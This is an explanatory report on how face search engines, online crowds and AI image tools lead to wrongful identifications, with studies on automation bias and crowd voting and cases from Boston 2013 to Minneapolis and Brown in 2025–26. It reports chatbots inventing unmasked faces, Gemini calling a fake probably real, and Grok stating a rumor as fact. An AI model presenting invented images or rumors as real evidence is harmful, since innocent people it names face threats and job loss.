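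Hua and colleagues measured how a face recognition system's answers affect people's accuracy. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether each pair matched. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated system, which they knew was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have done better by copying the system every time. When the system was wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% relative to its starting level. Each person saw only six such pairs, and the photos had disappeared by the time the system's answer appeared, so participants couldn't look again as an amateur investigator could.

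People can also miss obvious errors. In one version of the experiment in Carragher and Hancock (2022), *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, the system erred only on pairs of faces that more than 89% of people normally judge correctly. Participants often failed to correct these errors, and they overruled many of the system's correct answers.

The order of a list can bias even experts. In 2012, Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners lists of possible matches from a computer search, but secretly shuffled them. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. None of these experiments used the results page of a real face search engine. But FaceCheck.ID's "Certain Match" is very similar to the labels that Howard and colleagues tested, so it would be surprising if it had no effect.

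Human judgment is more useful when the person commits to it before seeing the software's answer. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers can prevent costly mistakes* (2018) describes a test of face examiners and algorithms in which researchers combined the separate decisions of one examiner and the leading algorithm. The pair made no errors, although neither was perfect alone. Combining their decisions worked because the examiner and the algorithm made different mistakes, and that advantage shrinks if the examiner sees the algorithm's answer first.

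### Do crowds do better?

The best evidence on crowds comes from efforts to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs. Kurt Luther's research group at Virginia Tech runs Civil War Photo Sleuth, a free website where volunteers upload portraits of unknown soldiers. Face recognition software suggests similar portraits of known soldiers, and the volunteers use uniforms and service records to choose among them.

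In the site's first month, in 2018, volunteers used it to name 88 soldiers in photos. A photo historian on the research team later judged that 75 of the names were possibly or definitely right. But 51 of the soldiers were easy to name, because the name was written on the photo or the site already held a copy of the same picture. The historian rejected only one of those names, but rejected 12 of the other 37, or about one in three. The volunteers were careful hobbyists who could consult military records and were not in a hurry.

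The group then tested whether a paid crowd could help. *Second Opinion* (Mohanty, Abdol-Hamid and colleagues, 2019) used five portraits of soldiers whose names the researchers knew. Each portrait came with five candidate photos, which were another photo of the same man and the four most similar photos of other men from his army. Two experts worked on each portrait, and for each expert, a separate group of six crowd workers judged each candidate. Each of the 300 workers saw only one pair and did not see a similarity score or anyone else's answer.

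The workers recognized the right man in 52 of 60 judgments, but they also said "same person" in 138 of 240 judgments of a wrong candidate (57.5%). Averaging the six answers for each pair kept the right man every time, but it also kept the wrong candidate in 25 of 40 cases (62.5%), a slightly higher error rate than that of the individual workers.

The mathematics of voting predicts this. If each person independently has a 21% chance of accepting a false match, as with Edakoth's hardest pairs, a majority of five people will accept it less than 7% of the time. If each has a 57.5% chance, a majority of 101 people will accept it about 94% of the time. Adding voters makes the majority more reliable only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong about that particular pair. A very close look-alike may fool most people, in which case a larger crowd is more likely to accept the false match.

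Mohanty and colleagues got much better results by giving each "different" vote four times the weight of a "same" vote. This rejected the wrong candidate in 30 of 40 cases and kept the right man every time. The weighting makes some sense because strangers can share a nose and a hairline, but one clear difference in a permanent feature rules a person out. However, the researchers chose the weights after seeing the votes, and the 40 cases involved only 20 different wrong candidates. The rule needs a test on new photos before anyone relies on it.

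The crowd did not change any expert's mind. The experts had found the right man every time, but their reported precision implies that they had also accepted two wrong candidates in total, and they kept those too. Afterwards they rated the task as easier, at 4.5 out of 5 instead of 3.7, and several said they felt more confident, so a second opinion can evidently increase confidence without improving accuracy.

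Crowd workers judged 58.4% of candidates correctly when they shared the candidate's race and 41% when they didn't. This is worrying because software also produces more false matches for some groups, as the previous section described. White and colleagues saw the opposite pattern in their passport lists, where participants did slightly better with non-white applicants. They suggest that the software had found closer look-alikes for white Australians, who made up most of the database.

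### When votes depend on each other

The workers in Second Opinion answered separately, but people in a comment thread do not. They see the candidate's photo next to the probe, often with a name and a score, and they read what others have already said. Their errors are therefore correlated. If *n* people vote and the correlation between any two of their errors is *r*, their average is about as informative as that of

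*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With 1,000 commenters and a correlation of just 0.2, that is five people. The 0.2 is only an illustration, since nobody in these studies measured it for a real thread. But when *r* is above zero, the result can never exceed 1/*r*, however many people join in. Ten users who each run the same search and get the same stranger haven't confirmed anything either. They have repeated one measurement ten times.

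In the group's latest project, *SleuthTalk*, Yuan, Mohanty and Luther (2026) added private workspaces to Civil War Photo Sleuth to make discussion more careful. Up to nine invited people can compare a shortlist feature by feature, discuss it and take a poll. Six participants created nine projects. They liked the privacy and reported more confidence in their identifications, but the study did not measure whether those identifications were correct. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that small groups can reinforce shared assumptions and may rely too heavily on the algorithm that supplied the shortlist.

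In one of the nine projects, members first rated whether a particular candidate was the man in the photo, and he received six "not sure" votes. In a later poll, which asked them to choose the best match or "none", he got four votes, enough for the site to let the project's creator publish his name. Members could have voted for him without being convinced that he was the man, because even a slight preference could make him their best match. The creator decided not to publish, but on social media someone could easily have reported the same poll as a majority identifying him.

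New evidence can settle a doubtful match when more opinions about the same two faces cannot. One Photo Sleuth user got a strong match for an unknown officer but doubted it, because the portrait came from a New Hampshire studio and the candidate had served in a New York regiment. He then learned that the candidate had grown up in New Hampshire. Months later, one of the site's researchers found another copy of the portrait in a dealer's display case, with the officer's name written on the back.

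## What happens when the searched face was made by AI?

When an AI model reconstructs a masked or blurred face, it invents the missing detail. The result can look like a good photo, but a face search will find people who resemble the reconstruction.

### Why a filled-in face adds no evidence

Inpainting means filling in a missing part of a picture, and many inpainting tools use diffusion models. Developers train these models by adding random noise to real photos and having a network predict the noise, which teaches the network to remove it. To complete a masked face, the network starts from random noise and removes it step by step, using the visible eyes and forehead as a guide so that the new parts fit them. Different starting noise produces a different mouth and jaw.

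Many people have similar eyes and foreheads but different jaws. If *v* is the visible part of the face and *h* the hidden part, the model in effect draws one *h* from P(*h* | *v*), its estimate of which lower faces go with that upper face. The draw depends only on *v*, the model and the noise, and the noise has nothing to do with the person in the picture. If the model knows faces in general but not this particular one, then

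P(person | *v*, *h*) = P(person | *v*).

The AI-drawn jaw adds no information about who the person is beyond what was already in the eyes and forehead. A better model draws more realistic jaws, but they don't add any either.

*HiMFR* (2022), a system for recognizing masked faces, relies on a model that can generate several plausible completions of the same face. It keeps one based on a network's scores for realism. That completion can look realistic but have the wrong jaw, and users rarely see the alternatives.

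The model can complete a face much more accurately if it has other photos of the person. *When Diffusion Models Forget Who You Are* (Ding, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared completed faces with the real ones on a scale where 1 means identical embeddings. A general inpainting model scored 0.326, and the paper's own system, which had five reference photos of each person, scored 0.766. But an investigator who could supply the right reference photos would already know who the person was.

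### How close the invented faces come

Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok. They first removed the lower half of 400 faces and asked the tools to restore it, using only 80 of the faces for Grok. They then gave ChatGPT and Gemini photos of 91 US senators in medical masks and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. ArcFace, a widely used face recognition network, scored the similarity of each pair from −1 to 1.

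| Photos compared | Average similarity score |
|---|---|
| Two real photos of the same person | 0.71 |
| Face with its lower half restored, and the original photo | 0.34 (ChatGPT), 0.51 (Grok), 0.52 (Gemini) |
| Senator with the mask removed by AI, and an official portrait | 0.37 (Gemini), 0.41 (ChatGPT) |
| Two strangers of the same sex and race | 0.04 |

The senator test is more realistic, because a restored half-face keeps the pose and lighting of the photo it is compared with. At a threshold that allows one false match in 100 comparisons, 8.1% of the unmasked senators failed to match their own portraits. At one in a million, 52.3% failed, compared with about 0.005% for pairs of real photos. An unknown person's unmasked face would probably match less often, since the models may have trained on many pictures of senators.

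The result also depends on chance. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask the same senator 100 times, and the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Two users with the same video frame could therefore get quite different candidate lists.

Nearly half of the senators still matched at the strictest threshold, presumably because the eyes and forehead were real, so Gizmodo was too harsh in calling AI unmasking "roughly as useful as picking a random photo from the internet." But the scores are too low for a search of a huge index. If strangers' scores follow the bell curve that Cooper and Farid fitted to them, the best match among a billion strangers would score roughly 0.5, though this is only a rough guide because it stretches the curve far beyond the data. A second real photo of the same person, at around 0.71, would usually beat that stranger. An AI-unmasked face scores only around 0.4, so the top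 result would usually be the wrong person even if the right one were in the index.

### Sharpening a blurry face

A blurry photo still contains traces of the whole face, whereas a mask completely hides the lower half. An enhancement tool might put those traces into a form that recognition software handles better. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that enhancement raised recognition accuracy by 55.4 percentage points. But the researchers had degraded good photos themselves, and that damage is probably easier to undo than the poor quality of night footage from a cheap security camera.

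*Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (Norman and Farid, 2025) reports much less encouraging results. The researchers built lineups of six photos, one of the right person and five of the most similar strangers. ArcFace picked the right person in 89.5% of them. Accuracy fell to 77.8% after one program turned every face toward the camera and another sharpened it. With this treatment, ArcFace succeeded on about 32% of the lineups it had failed before, but failed on 60% of those it had gotten right. Accuracy rose to 92.8% when the researchers treated only the lineups that a separate classifier predicted would fail. An amateur with a single still image has no such classifier and can't tell whether the enhancement has helped.

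Chatbots can alter a picture much more freely. After the assassination of Charlie Kirk in September 2025, people gave Grok the FBI's security-camera images of the suspect. PolitiFact found that Grok had turned a US flag design into a white patch with random shapes, and that one request for better quality produced a lookalike of the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. A sheriff's office in Utah shared an image with a Grok watermark, calling it "much clearer" than the others, and later edited the post to say it appeared to be AI-enhanced. When the police released the suspect's mugshot, some people were confused because it looked nothing like the enhanced pictures. Someone who knew him could have seen one of those pictures and ruled him out.

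AI tools can alter objects as well as faces. CP24 (2026) reported that tools applied to images from the Minneapolis shootings of January 2026 had generated a sharp, detailed weapon that did not match the original.

Police have had to reject several of these pictures as inaccurate. In May 2025, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police in Saskatchewan asked the public to stop sharing an AI image made from a police artist's sketch because it did not match witnesses' descriptions (CJWW, 2025). According to Greater Belize Media's *Police Slam 'Reckless' AI Suspect Post Amid Funez Murder Investigation*, Belize's police called a news blog reckless for posting an AI picture of a murder suspect and said the real suspect looked nothing like it.

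The practice continued through the summer of 2026. Lead Stories' *AI-Enhanced 'Reflecting Pool Dipper' Images Do NOT Reliably Identify Suspect* (2026) explains that clear pictures of a person wanted by the US Park Police in June were AI versions of blurry footage. In August, Lead Stories' *Viral Images Are NOT Photos Or Screenshots Showing Real Face* (2026) traced the supposed face of a Warsaw attacker to AI as well, and one user admitted having enhanced a screenshot. Neither fact-check describes anyone running a face search, but the images show the kind of sharp, well-lit face that users are asked to upload to a face search engine.

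### Minneapolis, January 2026

On January 7, 2026, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Bystanders filmed him, but he kept his face covered. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) describes how X users soon began uploading frames from the video and asking Grok to remove the mask. Grok generated images of an unmasked man, smiling in one and holding his phone with both hands in another. Someone posted one of the fakes on Facebook and urged readers to call the Minneapolis police.

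Some of the images got more than a million views in a single post, according to Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026). When Gizmodo asked another chatbot, Gemini, about one of the fakes, it answered that the image was probably a real photograph.

By that evening the name "Steve Grove" was circulating with the face. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke the next morning to find his personal and business Facebook pages full of accusations. He had never been to Minnesota and did not work for ICE. He told a local newspaper that he never goes by "Steve" and has "20 inches of hair on my head". Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal. *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent* (Thompson, 2026) documents that other users were meanwhile telling people to contact the county prosecutor and demand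 charges against "Steve Grove".

A face search engine may have falsely matched the fake image to the gun shop owner, or the mistake may have started with his name. Gizmodo wrote that people "appear to be" running the fake images through face recognition and getting wrong results, and Tuquero notes that the gun shop owner does resemble the invented face. But the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, the main local newspaper, is also named Steve Grove, and Gizmodo suggested that the rumor may have started with him. If it did, people could have looked up other men with that name and settled on one who happened to look like the picture. The gun shop owner would resemble the fake in either case, so the resemblance can't show whether people started with the name or a face search.

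NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) and Thompson both found the origin of the name unclear. Cooper and Farid, who mention only the publisher, write that the unmasked image led to the misidentification, but one of the two sources they cite is NPR's report. The role of face search in this case is unproven. The fake image still did harm because it gave people a face to attach to the name.

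An X account with 155,000 followers that covers crime in Minneapolis attacked the publisher too, writing that he and his newspaper shared responsibility for the shooting, according to Misbar (2026). The Star Tribune said it suspected a coordinated disinformation campaign. On January 8 it used court records to identify the agent as a different man. The homeland security secretary had said a car had dragged the same agent in an earlier incident, and the records of such an incident named him.

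Users also misidentified the victim. In a post with more than 600,000 views, a user asked people to honor Good's memory and included a photo of a short-haired woman in a green sweater. Briceño (2026), in *This isn't a photo of Renee Nicole Good*, ran a reverse image search and found the picture in a 2020 Facebook post by the English department of the university Good had attended. The post congratulated the winners of a poetry prize, including Good, but the woman in the green sweater had a different name in the captions. Somebody had probably found the right page and copied the wrong picture. Reverse image search works well for catching this kind of error because a real photo has an earlier source. An AI-reconstructed face has no original except the frame that someone altered, and the search may return only other copies of the fake.

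### The ICE List

The ICE List, a website that names immigration officers, deliberately uses AI-reconstructed faces. Dominick Skinner, an Irish activist living in the Netherlands, founded it in June 2025. He said his team could reveal a face if at least 35% of it was visible, according to Ng's Politico article *AI is unmasking ICE officers. Can Washington do anything about it?* That is less than the half of a face that Cooper and Farid gave the chatbots in their first test. Skinner would not say which AI model his team's tool was built on.

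The team takes screenshots from videos of arrests and raids and uses AI to estimate what each officer's unmasked face looks like. Volunteers then search for that face on PimEyes and similar services. Skinner estimated that about 60% of the results were wrong, and said volunteers put the matches through another process before posting names. When Ng wrote, Skinner estimated that at least 20 of the more than 100 ICE employees on the list were masked officials named this way. The Catalan newspaper Ara credits AI with about a hundred, but it may have confused that figure with the whole list.

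Suppose volunteers receive 100 candidates and do nothing but compare faces. At the 60% rate, 60 of the candidates would be wrong and 40 would be right. If the volunteers did as well as the untrained reviewers in the previous section, who accepted 21% of the hardest false matches and 67% of the true ones, they would accept about 13 wrong people and 27 right ones, so about a third of the names they accepted would be wrong.

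This example does not measure the ICE List's error rate, because its volunteers use other checks. ICE did not comment on the accuracy of the names when Politico asked. To bring wrong names down to 1% while keeping the same 27 right ones, the volunteers' checks would have to reject all but about one in 200 of the wrong candidates. People can't be that accurate by comparing faces, least of all when one of the faces is partly invented. Checking employment might work, since very few look-alikes will work for ICE. Even then, a profile that lists ICE as an employer doesn't show that the person is the masked officer in a particular video.

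The list has since grown mostly by other means. In January 2026, Skinner said that a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) employee had leaked him details of about 4,500 personnel, including 2,000 frontline officers, as Putman (2026) reported in *'ICE List' doxxing site alleges DHS whistleblower leaked identities of 4,500 agents*. The site already had about 2,000 names. According to a WIRED analysis that month, described in Raw Story's *ICE agents out themselves on LinkedIn as Kristi Noem threatens prosecutions*, the site relied heavily on information that apparent DHS employees had themselves posted.

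According to *Reverse Palantir* (Manríquez, 2026), by February a partner organization was running the AI and more than 500 volunteers were helping the project. Hotel staff sent in guest lists, and baristas photographed the names on agents' coffee cups. These sources can also be wrong, but they don't depend on an AI-generated jaw.

The project has also come up in debates over bills to stop people from naming officers. On October 28, 2026, the nonprofit Distributed Denial of Secrets published records of more than 41,000 DHS employees and contractors. The ICE List said it was reviewing the records and would add enforcement personnel only after confirming their identities, as Manríquez (2026) reports in *ICE Agents Hid Behind Masks Under Trump. Europeans Published Their Names Online*.

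### Police did this before chatbots

Ng points out that US police were searching with altered and substitute faces years before the ICE List existed. In 2017, New York detectives had a pixelated image of a man suspected of stealing beer from a drugstore, and their face recognition system found no useful match. One detective thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so they searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. They picked a candidate from the results, and officers later arrested someone.

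The same department edited probe photos by hand. In one example, detectives covered a suspect's open mouth with the lips of a model found on Google. They also mirrored half a face to make a whole one, and used the cloning tool in photo-editing software to create a missing cheek and chin. At least half a dozen US departments allowed searches with artists' sketches.

Tests show that the success of a sketch search depends heavily on what the artist knows. In a 2013 study, a commercial system searched 10,000 images and returned a list of 200 for each sketch. The right person was on the list for 4.1% of hand-drawn sketches based on witnesses' descriptions and 6.7% of software-made composites. Choosing 200 images at random would have found the right person 2% of the time. A year later, NIST tested sketches that an artist had drawn while looking at photos of the people. The best algorithm put the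 right person among the top 50 in about 27% of searches, although the database held 640,000 other people.

Recognition software generally doesn't distinguish the parts of a probe that came from a camera from those that came from an artist, a detective or an AI model. It can give a high similarity score to a candidate largely because he resembles the invented parts. A person who then compares the candidate with the edited probe will see the same resemblance, so the comparison has to use the original image. If the original shows only the eyes above a mask, the reviewer can compare only the eyes.

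## Which wrongful identifications can be traced to face search?

Very few of the well-known wrongful identifications can be traced to face search. The best-documented case comes from Los Angeles in January 2021, when a PimEyes search led an online crowd to a man who lost his job within hours. The software probably found the right man, but people disagreed about what he was doing in the photo. In most other prominent cases, the crowd matched the faces by eye, or nobody has established how the crowd found the name, as with the Minneapolis gun shop owner. This is only weak evidence that face search rarely causes such mistakes, because people who post a stranger's name seldom explain how they got it.

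### What crowds did without face search

On April 18, 2013, the FBI released grainy pictures of two men it suspected of bombing the Boston Marathon three days earlier, and asked the public to help identify them. Sunil Tripathi, a 22-year-old student at Brown University, had been missing for a month, and his family was sharing his photo online to find him. That evening, a former high school classmate tweeted that Tripathi looked like the second suspect, according to *Rumors, False Flags, and Digital Vigilantes* (Starbird, Maddock and colleagues, 2014). Users of the forum Reddit took up the comparison. At 2:43 the next morning, someone tweeted that Boston police had identified both suspects and that Tripathi was one of them.

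The police had not mentioned Tripathi on their radio, according to CJR's *A closer look at the man wrongfully accused* (2015). An officer had spelled out an unrelated man's surname, starting with "M as in Mike", and the tweet gave "Mike" as the other suspect's first name.

Sunil Tripathi had died a month before the bombing, but his family was still looking for him. They had been getting accusing calls and messages since the evening, and at around 10 p.m. they took down the Facebook page they were using for the search, according to Mother Jones' *My Innocent Brother Was Made Into a Bombing Suspect*. Between 3 and 4 a.m. his sister missed 58 calls. Many of the callers that night were journalists, but his mother kept wanting to answer in case it was Sunil. The FBI named the real suspects shortly before 7 a.m.

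In August 2017, a T-shirt led Twitter users to mistake Kyle Quinn, an engineering professor, for a marcher at a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia. After the rally, an account with more than 350,000 followers posted a photo of the marcher in an "Arkansas Engineering" shirt and asked who recognized him. Users found Quinn's portrait on the University of Arkansas website and shared the two pictures side by side, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2017). Quinn had been more than 1,000 miles from the rally. More than 11,000 people retweeted the photo of the marcher, as Sini (2017) reported in *Professor wrongly labelled as racist in Charlottesville*. After someone posted Quinn's home address, he and his wife spent the night at a friend's house.

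This crowd had another wrong candidate, a known white supremacist who told people that he was the man in the T-shirt, then wrote that he had lied to mess with "leftists".

A researcher at Storyful, a company that verifies online images, told GBH (2017) that a trained person would have noticed that the marcher wore glasses and Quinn wasn't wearing any in his portrait. This is a weak clue, since people take their glasses off for photos. Finding out where Quinn had been was much more useful, and the university did that by phoning him.

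During the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, a man in a hat marked "CFD" threw a fire extinguisher at police officers. Many people assumed the letters stood for the Chicago Fire Department. According to the lawyer for David Quintavalle, a retired Chicago firefighter, a "self-appointed detective" then posted an old picture of Quintavalle and said he looked like the man in the hat (NBC Chicago, *'Needs to Stop:' Internet Users Misidentify Retired Chicago Firefighter as Riot Suspect*). Quintavalle had been at home celebrating his wife's birthday and had shopping receipts showing he was in the Chicago area. Callers told him he was a murderer and should rot in prison. Police stationed a car outside his house (CBS Chicago, *Former Chicago Firefighter Fights To Clear Name After Being Falsely Blamed*).

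The man in the hat had retired from the fire department of Chester, Pennsylvania. A friend had recognized him in the photos and called the police.

The editor of a fire service news site received Quintavalle's name from people across the country but refused to publish it without official confirmation, according to STATter911's *Twitter sleuths wrongly accuse retired firefighter in Capitol riot attack on police* (2021). Most of the senders had probably seen the same posts and were repeating one guess, so the number of tips did not confirm the name, though it could easily have seemed to.

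These crowds in effect ran a face search by hand. If a million people see a photo and each compares it with a thousand faces they know, they make a billion comparisons, although many people will know the same faces. Only people who notice a resemblance post a name, so the names posted belong to the closest look-alikes, just as a search of a large index returns the closest look-alikes. A T-shirt or hat narrows the search, but it also makes a coincidental resemblance seem more convincing.

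None of these accounts mentions a face search engine. For Boston and Charlottesville, that is fairly strong evidence that nobody used one, because PimEyes launched only in 2017 and was then a hobby project. It is weaker evidence in Quintavalle's case, because by 2021 people were running faces from the Capitol through PimEyes, and the lawyer's account doesn't explain how the amateur detective found the old picture.

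### Los Angeles: probably the right face, but perhaps the wrong story

On the day of the Capitol riot, supporters of Donald Trump also rallied near Los Angeles City Hall. A crowd of at least 20 surrounded a 25-year-old Black woman who had come across the rally while out with a friend. They shouted racial slurs, pepper-sprayed her and tore off her wig, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Black woman describes terrifying attack by Trump mob in L.A* (2021). In photos that went viral, a bearded man holds her from behind, her arms pinned to her sides, while another person sprays her in the face.

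According to VICE, a Twitter user then ran the bearded man's photo through PimEyes, which returned a picture of what appeared to be the same man on the staff page of a local Toyota dealership. Dozens of users soon shared his name, and some demanded to know whether Toyota still employed him. Hours later, Toyota tweeted that he no longer worked at any of its dealerships.

The match was probably correct. The dealership's owner fired the man over the photos, and its general counsel told VICE that the man "didn't deny" being in them, which is much better evidence than a similarity score. VICE could not reach the man or fully confirm his identity, so it did not name him. The general counsel also said that the man and the dealership had been "headed for a split" before January 6, so the photos may have hastened his departure rather than caused it.

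The accusation itself soon looked doubtful. The woman said the man had whispered that she was OK and that he wasn't going to hurt her, and she called him her "hero" in a television interview. The Los Angeles police said in a January 8 statement, *Woman Involved in Alleged Hate Crime Incident During Protest Located* (2021), that their investigation had found he "was not an aggressor". They said he had carried her away from the crowd and appeared to have been a good Samaritan.

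But other witnesses accused him of verbally abusing her and at least one other woman, and posted videos to support this, according to Common Dreams (2021). The photographer who took the viral pictures wrote that two bystanders had pulled the woman out, which is hard to reconcile with the police account. On January 9 the woman revised her view. She told NBC News that she had been disoriented and unable to see, and that although the man had sounded as if he was helping, "his actions didn't help", NBC Los Angeles reports.

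He may have been an attacker, a rescuer, or a hostile demonstrator who tried clumsily to stop things from getting worse. A photo of a man with his arms around a woman fits all three. Better face recognition wouldn't have settled the matter, because the open question was what he was doing.

PimEyes did affect what happened, though. By VICE's account, the man had lost his job before the woman spoke publicly about him, so the search left very little time for anyone to ask her. It also led the crowd straight to his employer, because PimEyes indexes staff pages and a match may well come from the person's workplace. The crowd needed only his face to find a staff page, not a T-shirt as in Charlottesville. Someone who knew him might have recognized him anyway, but probably not as fast.

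VICE's reporter also searched for their own face and got 376 results, including real photos and "hundreds of doppelgangers". But it is hard to find a well-documented case of an amateur publicly accusing such a doppelganger.

The closest parallel comes from Sri Lanka, where authorities put a US college student on a public list of suspects after the 2019 Easter bombings because of a face recognition mismatch. She received a wave of death threats. POGO's *Face Recognition in the Hands of Stalkers, Harassers, and Vigilantes* cites her case as a warning of what could happen when online sleuths post their own mismatches. The warning is reasonable, since the threats followed from the publication of a false match, which an amateur can also do. But strangers presumably trusted the list because officials had issued it, and an amateur's post wouldn't have that authority.

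### The hunts of 2025 and 2026

When reporters have traced wrongful identifications made in the amateur hunts after the 2025 shootings, they have mostly found causes other than face search, even though anyone could buy a search by then for about 50 cents.

The best-traced case followed the killing of Charlie Kirk in Utah on September 10, 2025. The day before, an X user had written that he hoped someone would "evaporate" Kirk, and he deleted his account after the shooting. People who searched for his username on Google Images found a photo of Michaela, a 29-year-old transgender woman in Seattle, as The Advocate's *No, this transgender woman is not the Charlie Kirk assassin* reports. Their only connection was that he had once reposted a joke of hers. Google said the repost could plausibly explain the result, because its image results for an account can include pictures the account shared. When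 the FBI released photos of a person of interest, users made collages that placed her picture beside them. She got hundreds of abusive messages, including death threats, and told the news agency AFP that some people wanted "to enact vigilante justice on me", as RNZ (2025) reported.

This image search began with a username and didn't compare faces. The software returned a picture relevant to the search words, and users assumed it showed the account's owner. They were therefore already expecting a resemblance when they looked at the FBI photos.

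Michael Mallinson, a 77-year-old retired banker in Toronto, was also accused of killing Kirk. He was apparently mistaken for the killer because he resembled a man police had briefly detained, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk's shooter on social media* (2025). The rumor seems to have started with an X account that posed as a Nevada television station, and one post naming him got nearly 3 million views. It is unclear how his photo came up. A face search would explain how someone found a look-alike in another country, but there are other possible explanations, and nobody has shown that a face search took place.

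Chatbots also make it harder to tell whether a wrongful identification came from face search. A Facebook post claimed that the speaker in a video of a political meeting was the man arrested for the shooting, and credited "video analysis" by Grok. Lead Stories' *Viral Video Does NOT Show Tyler Robinson Speaking At Event* (2025) explains that the video's original caption named somebody else, and that fact-checkers used a face comparison tool to confirm that the speaker and the arrested man were different people. The post doesn't show that Grok compared any faces, and Grok may have repeated a guess it found online.

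The fact-checkers used face recognition only to compare two known faces, which is more defensible than a face search. If both photos are clear, a low similarity score is good evidence that they show different people. A similar check might have cleared Quinn within minutes.

In December 2025, a gunman killed two students at Brown University. He wore a medical mask that defeated face recognition software, according to Fortune (2025). PolitiFact reports that two days after the shooting, an X account posted the name and photo of Mustapha Kharbouch, a Palestinian student at Brown, alongside a police picture of the suspect, and that the posts got hundreds of thousands of views. It is unclear how the account arrived at his name. Others claimed that his walk matched the gunman's, based on amateur "gait analysis" of protest footage. Kharbouch said he received "non-stop death threats", in a statement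 quoted in Axios' *Influencers play detective — and unleash chaos* (2025). Three days after the first posts about him, police found the real suspect, a former graduate student at Brown, dead.

Another error in the same hunt began with a name. Digital Journal reported that police had detained and released a military veteran, and that after the media named him, users shared photos of a different man with the same name. Comparing faces would have helped only if someone had a reliable photo of the veteran.

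Like face search, gait analysis can point to the wrong person, because among thousands of people some will walk like the suspect. Axios notes that The Blaze, a conservative news site, used gait analysis to accuse a former law enforcement officer of planting pipe bombs before the Capitol riot, and retracted the story that month. Axios also describes a flood of misinformation and deepfakes after the attack at Bondi Beach in Sydney, but does not trace any wrongful identification there to face search.

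Online crowds also hunt for people over trivial offenses. In September 2025, a woman at a baseball game in Miami took a home run ball from a father who had given it to his young son. Internet users wrongly identified her as a woman from New Jersey, and then as an employee of a school district, which said the fan had never worked there. The New Jersey woman wrote that she was about 20 years older and 50 pounds heavier than the fan, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Phillies Karen's identity is internet vigilantes' latest target* (2025). If her description was accurate, the crowd accepted a much poorer match than a good face search engine would probably have ranked first.

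The table compares the cases. Its last column gives the time from the first known naming to a public denial or an official correction, whichever came first.

| Case | Image | Tool | Evidence for the tool's role | Error | Harm | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, 2013 | FBI surveillance photos | None reported | A classmate's tweet claimed a likeness | Wrong face | Abuse of a grieving family | About 11 hours |
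| Charlottesville, 2017 | Photo of a marcher | University website | Users posted the two pictures together | Wrong face | Threats; home address posted | Same day |
| Sri Lanka, 2019 | Not reported | Face recognition used by authorities | POGO attributes the listing to a mismatch | Wrong face | Death threats | Not reported |
| Capitol firefighter, 2021 | Pictures of a man in a "CFD" hat | None reported | His lawyer described a claimed likeness | Wrong face | Threats; home address posted | About two days |
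| Los Angeles, 2021 | News photo | PimEyes | VICE traced the search to a staff page | Disputed story | Lost his job | About a day, then disputed again |
| Seattle woman, 2025 | Profile photo | Google Images, searched by username | Her account, which Google called plausible | Wrong face for a username | Death threats | About a day |
| Toronto banker, 2025 | Picture of a detained man | Unknown | None beyond a resemblance | Wrong face | Abusive messages | Same day |
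| Brown student, 2025 | Police picture of the suspect | Unknown | None; users cited his face and walk | Wrong face | Death threats | About three days |
| Baseball fan, 2025 | Video of the argument | Unknown | None | Wrong face, twice | Online harassment | About a day |

### How a name becomes harassment

What follows a wrongful identification is much the same whether the name comes from a face search, a classmate or a staff page. People usually start by reposting the claim, which often becomes more certain as it spreads. In Boston, "he looks like the suspect" became "police have identified him". Users also falsely claimed that police had identified Kharbouch, and people who accused Mallinson cited "Fox" because the impostor account had used that name. Starbird and colleagues note that a retweeted claim loses its connection to its original author, time and context, so later readers can't easily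 see that it began as a guess.

Chatbots can then repeat the claim as fact. One user received an answer from Grok that Mallinson "was apprehended at the scene", although others received answers that the connection was unconfirmed or discredited. Grok draws on posts from X, so a rumor there can shape its answer, which users can then post as apparent confirmation.

Once people have a name, they can look for that person's contact details. In the United States, data brokers (companies that collect and sell personal information) make this easy, because many run people-search sites that list addresses and phone numbers. The reports on these cases don't establish where the harassers got such details, but the details appeared quickly. In 2023, after a video of a racist rant in a Pennsylvania pizzeria, internet users published the phone numbers and addresses of three women who had nothing to do with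 it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Threatening calls and emails followed, and local police twice warned people to stop. A former British police officer told Full Fact that she relocated for her safety in 2026 after thousands of people misidentified her in connection with footage of an arrest.

Employers are an obvious target for an online crowd because they can punish people the crowd can't. Their response depends partly on what they can check. The University of Arkansas phoned Quinn, found that he was at home and issued a correction. Michaela's law firm knew she had been at work when Kirk was shot. The dealership in Los Angeles could also ask whether the man in the photos was its employee, but the answer would reveal only a mistaken identity. If the employee is the man in the photos but the story about him is false, answering truthfully can sound like admitting guilt.

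The accused may have no good way to respond. Quintavalle didn't use social media and learned of the accusation from screenshots that friends sent him. X had suspended Michaela's account, so she couldn't reply there. Attempts to protect the accused can also backfire. As a safety measure, Brown took down web pages that mentioned Kharbouch, but prominent accounts presented the missing pages as evidence of a cover-up. A senior US Justice Department official helped spread that suspicion, according to Axios.

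### False names spread faster than corrections

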